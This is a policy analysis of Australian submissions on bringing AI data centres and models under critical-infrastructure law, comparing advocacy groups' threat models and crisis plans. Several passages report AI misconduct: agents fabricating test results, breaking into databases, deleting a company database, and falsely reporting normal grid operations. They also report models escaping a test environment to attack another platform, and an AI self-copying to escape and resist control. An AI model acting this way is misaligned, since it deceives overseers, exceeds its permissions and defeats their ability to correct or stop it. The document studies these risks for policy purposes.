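Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on the Exposure Draft* (2026) proposed adding "a critical data storage or processing asset" as the tenth item in the list in section 4A(1). It also proposed changing section 8A(2)(d), where the department had listed "deployment of advanced, novel and emerging technology" among the risks that companies must minimise or eliminate. Read literally, the department's wording required a power company to avoid new technology, although the preceding paragraph required it to replace its old systems.

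The branch's version covered "the development, deployment or hosting of advanced, novel or emerging technology", but only when done "in a manner that could prejudice" Australia's social or economic stability, national security or defence.

The final rules took effect on 10 June 2026. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, they cover the "deployment or hosting" of such technology where this could harm the asset's "availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality". The government thus added hosting and limited the rule to harmful uses, as the branch had asked, but it left out development and replaced harm to the country with harm to the asset.

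Global Shield Australia's influence on the final rules is hard to judge. The rules use its phrase "in a manner that could prejudice", but officials could have copied this from the next paragraph of the draft, where it already appeared. The addition of hosting is better evidence of influence. However, the Department of Home Affairs' summary of the 27 submissions it received, *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Security of Critical Infrastructure*, mentions neither AI nor data centres.

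The final wording covers silent failures better than the branch's own wording. A power company's forecasting model can be unreliable long before it threatens national stability, and the company now has to address that risk by June 2027. The word "hosting" would cover a power company that ran a model on its own servers, but it achieves less while data centres remain exempt from the stricter rules.

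Adding data centres to the list might not have achieved much either. Global Shield Australia notes that the government's Hosting Certification Framework may already cover many of them and can exempt them from keeping a risk management program. It wants that framework to be at least as strict as the new rules.

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program)* (2026) lists the amending instrument as no longer in force after 7 September 2026. Australian law routinely repeals such instruments once they have amended the main rules, so the listing doesn't mean that the duties have lapsed.

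The Act's coverage could still widen. Slay recommended that Home Affairs lead an examination of how AI, among other technologies and threats, affects the Act. The government accepted the review's recommendations in principle, which commits it to study this but not to regulate any model or data centre. Corrs Chambers Westgarth expects the department to consult on extending the stricter rules to more types of asset.

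### What counts as loss of control

Global Shield Australia's wording on loss of control became milder over these months:

| Submission | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, on data centres | Behaviour that operators "cannot predict, monitor or constrain" | A hazard for data centres to manage |
| December 2025, on models | Behaviour that operators "cannot reliably predict, monitor, or constrain" | A hazard for model providers to manage |
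| February 2026 | "unintended or unpredictable output or actions" | A reason for more human oversight |
| May 2026 | "unpredictable or uncontrolled systems" | A topic for official guidance |

The word "reliably" makes a large difference. The first version describes something closer to an emergency, but the second could cover a model that is working normally, because nobody can reliably predict everything a current language model will write.

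The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the February or May submissions. The change may reflect the audience, since the later consultations were about rules for infrastructure companies. A water company can also test for "unpredictable output". But it could check its chatbot for mistakes and decide that was enough, without asking whether anyone could stop an agent with access to its pumps. None of the three submissions describes what adequate control of a model would involve.

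### Models that run abroad

A rule about Australian data centres would not apply to a model that runs in Singapore or Oregon, even if a hospital in Sydney uses it. This is a serious weakness, because the branch itself expects Australia to import most of its advanced AI. Strict rules for local centres might also encourage developers to serve Australian customers from abroad.

The proposal to cover models directly would partly solve the problem by putting duties on the provider wherever its computers are. The branch does not explain how Australia would inspect a foreign developer or enforce those duties. The maximum civil penalty for failing to keep a proper risk management program is generally A$330,000 for a company, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, which is negligible for a large AI developer. Participants in Slay's consultations already called the Act's penalties "toothless", and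 the review recommended real enforcement. A power to stop infrastructure companies from using a product would probably worry a foreign developer much more than the penalty.

Supply chain mapping addresses the problem through customers. By June 2028, companies under the stricter rules must map the supply chains of their major suppliers and critical components. They must also assess which foreign laws apply to each major supplier and how much control that supplier has over the asset. Global Shield Australia supported this and asked for guidance on AI, whose supply chains are particularly hard to trace.

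For example, a water company might buy leak-detection software from a small Melbourne firm that built it on an American developer's model, which runs on a third company's servers. The water company would have a contract only with the Melbourne firm. A neighbouring water company might choose a competing product and still depend on the same American model. Neither would discover this unless it looked beyond its direct supplier.

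Companies told the Department of Home Affairs that such supply chains were difficult to trace. The department limited the duty to major suppliers and promised guidance with practical examples. In May, Global Shield Australia also asked it to clarify that companies should look for suppliers that could compromise their systems or data, as well as for possible outages. This matters for AI because a model that has been tampered with may keep running without an outage. Still, mapping suppliers doesn't create alternatives to them. The department accepts that some suppliers may have a monopoly and doesn't require companies to stop using a risky one.

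### Costs and industry's view

The government's impact analysis, *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026), estimates that the stricter rules will cost businesses A$57.5 million a year. This assumes the rules add 10% to the A$574.5 million annual cost of the existing programs. If they added 5% or 15%, the cost would be A$28.7 million or A$86.2 million, respectively. On the central estimate, the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one severe electricity disruption every 22 years.

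The analysis does not cover AI data centres, but it allows a rough guess. The department counted 627 programs, so an existing program costs about A$916,000 a year on average, and the stricter rules add about A$92,000. An AI data centre that newly had to comply with both might pay around A$1 million a year. The true figure could be very different, because the older costs date from a 2022 estimate and most of the programs belong to electricity companies. That amount is small for a huge data centre but large for a start-up that runs one specialised model, which is a good reason to have a threshold.

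Slay reports that written submissions "overwhelmingly support" extending the Act to AI services, large cloud providers and several other technologies. The review's appendix lists 14 of the 50 submissions as supporting wider coverage, under a heading that also includes drones and satellites, and two as urging caution. One of those two, which the review groups with the rail sector, warned that heavily prescriptive rules raise costs. Support is therefore strong among the submissions listed as addressing the subject, but these are a minority of the total.

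Companies already under the Act have reason to be wary of more duties. In Slay's survey, 58.9% of those who answered the question said compliance had cost more than they expected, and 55.6% reported overlap with other regulations. The Australian Logistics Council's *Submission* (2026) supported stronger security but stressed that freight companies had few cyber security and engineering specialists.

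Global Shield Australia asked for a larger budget for the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, which oversees compliance with the Act. The centre would also need specialists who understand how models are trained, so that it could judge whether a developer's safeguards against backdoors were adequate. The new AI Safety Institute would be a sensible place to look for them.

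## How Global Shield's position compares with that of AI-focused organisations

Global Shield Australia asked in December 2025 for AI to come under the SOCI Act. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works heavily on AI but also on disaster policy, had already made a similar request in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that opened in October 2024. Its *Cyber Security Legislative Package* explains that the charity wanted the Act's definition of data storage assets to explicitly include AI systems and models.

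The two groups have responded to four of the same government consultations. The first, on Australia's cyber security strategy, is the most useful for comparing them because its questions were broad enough for each group to choose its own subjects. Both responded on 29 August 2025.

### Five threats

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) describes five threats from AI:

- **Unreliable agent actions:** an agent pursues the goal it was given, but incompetently. For example, it claims to have tested a system's security when it has made up the results.
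- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Asked to do market research, it breaks into confidential databases.
- **Open-weight misuse:** someone removes the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model gives people the expertise to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
- **Loss of control:** an AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself or by improving its own abilities.

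Global Shield Australia's six trends also covered agents and novice attackers, but not biological weapons or open-weight models. Omitting open-weight models matters for its infrastructure proposals because nobody can recall or patch these models once people have downloaded them, and an attacker can run them without using a regulated data centre. Good Ancestors cites research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place, and about 95% without them. It says much less than Global Shield Australia about the danger of many services depending on the same model.

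The groups also relied on different evidence. Global Shield Australia's main example was the CrowdStrike failure, which had nothing to do with AI. Good Ancestors used recent AI incidents, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's database in July 2025, and developers' warnings about their own models. The CrowdStrike failure is better evidence of how far a fault can spread, but only the AI incidents show what an agent might do.

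Global Shield Australia's August submission does not use the phrase "loss of control". Its closest term is "overall controllability", one of the qualities that Australian assessors could test. Global Shield Australia did use the phrase in December, but with a much broader meaning than Good Ancestors gives it. Good Ancestors, a charity, would class much of what that meaning covers as unreliable or unauthorised action, and use "loss of control" only for an escape.

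The narrower definition is more useful for planning. An agent that issues unexplained refunds and a model that copies itself onto outside servers need very different responses. A company that puts both under one heading in its plan will probably prepare for the refunds rather than the self-copying model.

### The Stress Test

Good Ancestors took its estimates from its own AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. It borrowed the method from the UK's national risk assessment. For each threat, the experts judged how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be if it happened, and whether the government's existing measures were adequate.

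Moderate harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and catastrophic harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer.

| Threat | Measures inadequate | At least moderate harm likely (55% chance or more) | Harm at least significant, if it happens | Harm catastrophic, if it happens |
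|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The experts thus considered loss of control the least likely of the five and the worst if it happened. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the researchers about their survey, puts the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20% over five years, compared with 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities. The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority for policy.

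The article also compares these results with the British government's estimates for other dangers and finds loss of control similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The attempt is useful because British officials have avoided this comparison by keeping loss of control in a separate register. But different people made the two sets of estimates, and the pandemic estimates can draw on past pandemics.

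The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Good Ancestors campaigns for an AI Act and helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, which publicised the survey. Two of the contributors quoted in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) work on AI safety or governance. People who choose such careers are more likely than most to think the risks are serious. The 93% figure is good evidence that such specialists consider the government unprepared, but weaker evidence of what a broader group would think.

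A further problem is that the scale's top category has no upper limit. A heatwave that killed 1,500 people and an AI system that killed everyone in Australia would both score "catastrophic".

In a rough calculation, a 15% chance of loss of control killing 1,000 people is an expected loss of 150 lives. A 45% chance of losing 600, the middle of the experts' range for dangerous capabilities, is an expected loss of 270, so misuse looks like the bigger problem. But if loss of control killed even 1% of Australians, about 280,000 people, a 15% chance of it would be an expected loss of 42,000. The order of priorities depends on how bad the worst cases are, which the survey didn't measure. An all-hazards assessment that used the same scale wouldn't measure this either.

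Unauthorised agent actions, one of the five threats, have since occurred. In July 2026, SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reported that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another technology platform. This incident and the four involving Claude fit the threat's description almost exactly, but they don't show that the damage will reach A$20 million.

### What the two groups asked for

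Good Ancestors began its ten recommendations with an Australian AI Safety Institute and an AI Act. The Act would make developers publish safety frameworks and a report on each model's abilities and risks. It would let a regulator or minister make recognised international standards compulsory, and hold open-weight models to a higher standard because their safeguards are easier to remove. Good Ancestors also wanted mandatory safety testing during development. Models that passed set benchmarks would face extra measures, possibly including temporary limits on deployment.

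Global Shield Australia asked for none of this in August. It concentrated on the government's crisis powers, exercises and risk assessments. But both groups wanted Australia to build an industry of independent AI assessors, and both wanted a clearer picture of which infrastructure depends on which AI systems.

Global Shield Australia and Good Ancestors differed most sharply over crisis plans. Global Shield Australia wanted the government to integrate its national cyber response plan more closely with its all-hazards crisis arrangements. Good Ancestors wanted it to separate AI incidents from other cyber incidents and write an AI Crisis Plan, with procedures for containing a model, shutting down agents and warning everyone whose products used the model. Grundy and Sadler, two of the charity's staff, warn in *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that without such a plan the government could face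 an AI incident with "relationships with the wrong actors".

Good Ancestors has the better case on the details. If a model that several banks use starts behaving dangerously on a Sunday night, someone in Canberra needs to know whom to call at the developer and what to ask for. A general crisis plan is unlikely to include that. But if the banks then stop working, people will need cash and food whatever the cause, and supplying them doesn't require a separate AI plan. An AI annex to the general plan would cover both needs.

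The government has since set up the institute but has not passed an AI Act. Cyber Daily's *Experts excited by Australian AI Safety Institute opportunities* described the institute in January 2026 as soon to launch. Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* reported that the National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government had earlier proposed.

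### Converging on infrastructure law

Later that month the groups' requests became almost identical. Global Shield Australia's submission to the review of the SOCI Act is dated 20 December, and Good Ancestors' *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure* is dated 22 December. Both groups wanted the Act to cover AI data centres and later AI models, and they suggested much the same grounds for a threshold. The requests are similar enough that the groups may have worked together.

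As an example of the gap, Good Ancestors cited a A$7 billion site in Sydney that OpenAI and the data centre company NEXTDC had announced. The charity thought the Act would probably not cover it.

It also gave a reason for regulation that applies even if no essential service depends on AI. In one of its scenarios, a foreign actor rents computing power in Sydney and uses it to train and run a model that attacks Australian banks. The intelligence agency traces the attacks to the data centre, but the operator struggles to identify the customer responsible. The Act doesn't cover the centre, so the government can't use the Act to order the operator to cut that customer off.

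In February 2026 Global Shield Australia and Good Ancestors both asked the government to extend its stricter risk management rules to data storage and processing assets. Good Ancestors' *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence* also included examples for official guidance. One was an AI system that manages an electricity grid and confidently reports normal operations while failures spread, which is very close to what Global Shield Australia calls silent failure.

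Global Shield Australia and Good Ancestors made complementary proposals in April and May 2026 about the minister's powers to give directions and restrict products. Global Shield Australia wanted to widen the grounds for using the powers. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) argues that a minister can't judge whether an AI product is dangerous without information that only its developer has. It recommends compulsory disclosure by developers of frontier models and a system for reporting AI incidents, which could start as voluntary. The minister would find it hard to use wider powers well without this information, and could do little with it under a law that covered only spies and saboteurs.

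Good Ancestors also advocates all-hazards planning, and its position on risk assessment is much the same as Global Shield's. In its evidence to the inquiry that opened in 2024, it asked for an all-hazards national risk assessment that would consider future risks from AI. In a submission on disaster policy, it listed "backsliding on all-hazards thinking" among the problems that needed reform.

### Where other groups would act

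A government can intervene when a company develops an AI model, when the company releases it, when others deploy it, or after something goes wrong. Global Shield Australia mostly works on the last two stages. It would put binding duties on infrastructure companies and data centres, and give ministers clearer powers in a crisis. Its proposals affect development mainly through the risk management programs of data centres that train models. Good Ancestors wants action at all four stages.

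The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, prepares emergency plans for AI incidents. Like Global Shield, it works on crisis response, but its plans cover a single hazard.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for US policy on AI risk, has sought requirements that developers must meet before releasing a model. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it. At the federal level, the fund has put more emphasis on competition. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, the fund argues that the US has little time left to influence international rules, protect important technologies and "stay ahead in the race".

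The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, thinks the race to build advanced AI is itself the problem. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several futures, including light regulation similar to today's, one country controlling AI development worldwide, and rival powers sabotaging each other's projects. It concludes that all except "Off Switch and Halt" appear to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It urges the US national security community to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements.

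MIRI researchers have also proposed such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, aims to stop dangerous advances in capability until development can proceed safely, while preserving people's access to current, safe applications. The agreement would act on governments and, through them, on every frontier developer, at the earliest stage and in the strongest way.

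The positions of Global Shield Australia and Good Ancestors are therefore closer than those of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and MIRI. A group that focuses on AI may want either faster development under better rules or no further development for now.

A limited search found no position from Global Shield on pauses, licences or treaties for AI, and no response to a consultation specifically about AI, though it may have expressed such views elsewhere. The Australian submissions all answered questions about cyber security or infrastructure, which partly explains why treaties don't come up. But Good Ancestors used the same cyber security consultation to ask Australia to negotiate a global framework with "capability ceilings", or limits on how capable AI systems may become.

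### Prevention or preparedness

Good Ancestors argues for prevention and wants the government to intervene while a new technology is being developed. It objects to a strategy that accepts the technology's risks as inevitable and puts all its effort into "preparing and responding". Greg Sadler, the Stress Test's lead author, compared making Australian businesses responsible for risks inside a developer's model to telling motorists to install their own airbags.

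Sadler's comparison is a fair criticism of relying on infrastructure companies' risk management programs. A water company can keep a model away from its pumps, but it has no way to find a backdoor that the developer missed. The criticism applies less to Global Shield Australia's later proposals, which would also put duties on model providers.

MIRI's position implies a more serious objection, which Good Ancestors doesn't make in its submission. A preparedness plan works only if enough people and institutions survive to carry it out. Stored fuel and practised procedures help a country through a temporary crisis, but they are useless if everyone is dead. If extinction is at all likely, a plan that reduces the damage from every lesser disaster may still leave most of the expected harm in place, as the calculation with the Stress Test figures suggests.

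Good Ancestors warns that an escaped AI system could also use its abilities to resist attempts to regain control. Emergency planners don't face this kind of resistance in a flood. They have some experience of intelligent opponents, such as armies and hackers, but not of one that may be running on the computers they need for the response.

Global Shield's whole approach rests on the basic all-hazards argument that shared plans help whatever the cause of a crisis. Global Shield Australia agrees that good risk management by infrastructure operators should be the main strategy, but says the government must plan for the possibility that this will not be enough. The same reasoning applies to prevention at AI developers, because even a strict AI Act could fail, and Australia would then want working crisis powers.

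Another argument for Global Shield's position is that preparedness measures are easier to pass. Good Ancestors supports its case partly with forecasts that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. A minister who finds those forecasts absurd can still vote for a national risk assessment, because it would be worth having for cyberattacks and storms alone. But this broader appeal also makes it easier for the minister to stop there and say that the government has dealt with AI.

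All-hazards work can also include prevention. Global Shield Australia describes its aim as helping governments "prevent and prepare for all forms of risk", and a duty to guard model weights against theft is a form of prevention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* supports treating the hazards together because AI is now part of biological research, cyber operations and nuclear stability, and so changes how the other risks arise and spread. The federation based the report on meetings it held with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on training the most powerful models in 2023, so a group can evidently want AI development to stop and still see value in working across hazards.

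MIRI's off switch is a kind of preparedness. Governments would build the ability to halt AI development before deciding to use it, just as Global Shield Australia wants ministers to have tested powers ready before a crisis. The powers differ in reach, however. An Australian minister might one day be able to order a data centre in Sydney to stop running a model, but the order would not affect copies in Oregon or Shenzhen.

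Australia can't stop an American company from training a new AI model, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make its hospitals less dependent on a single model. This is a good reason for an Australian branch to put preparedness first. The reason is much weaker for Global Shield's Washington office, whose lobbyists work with Congress, which could stop the company.
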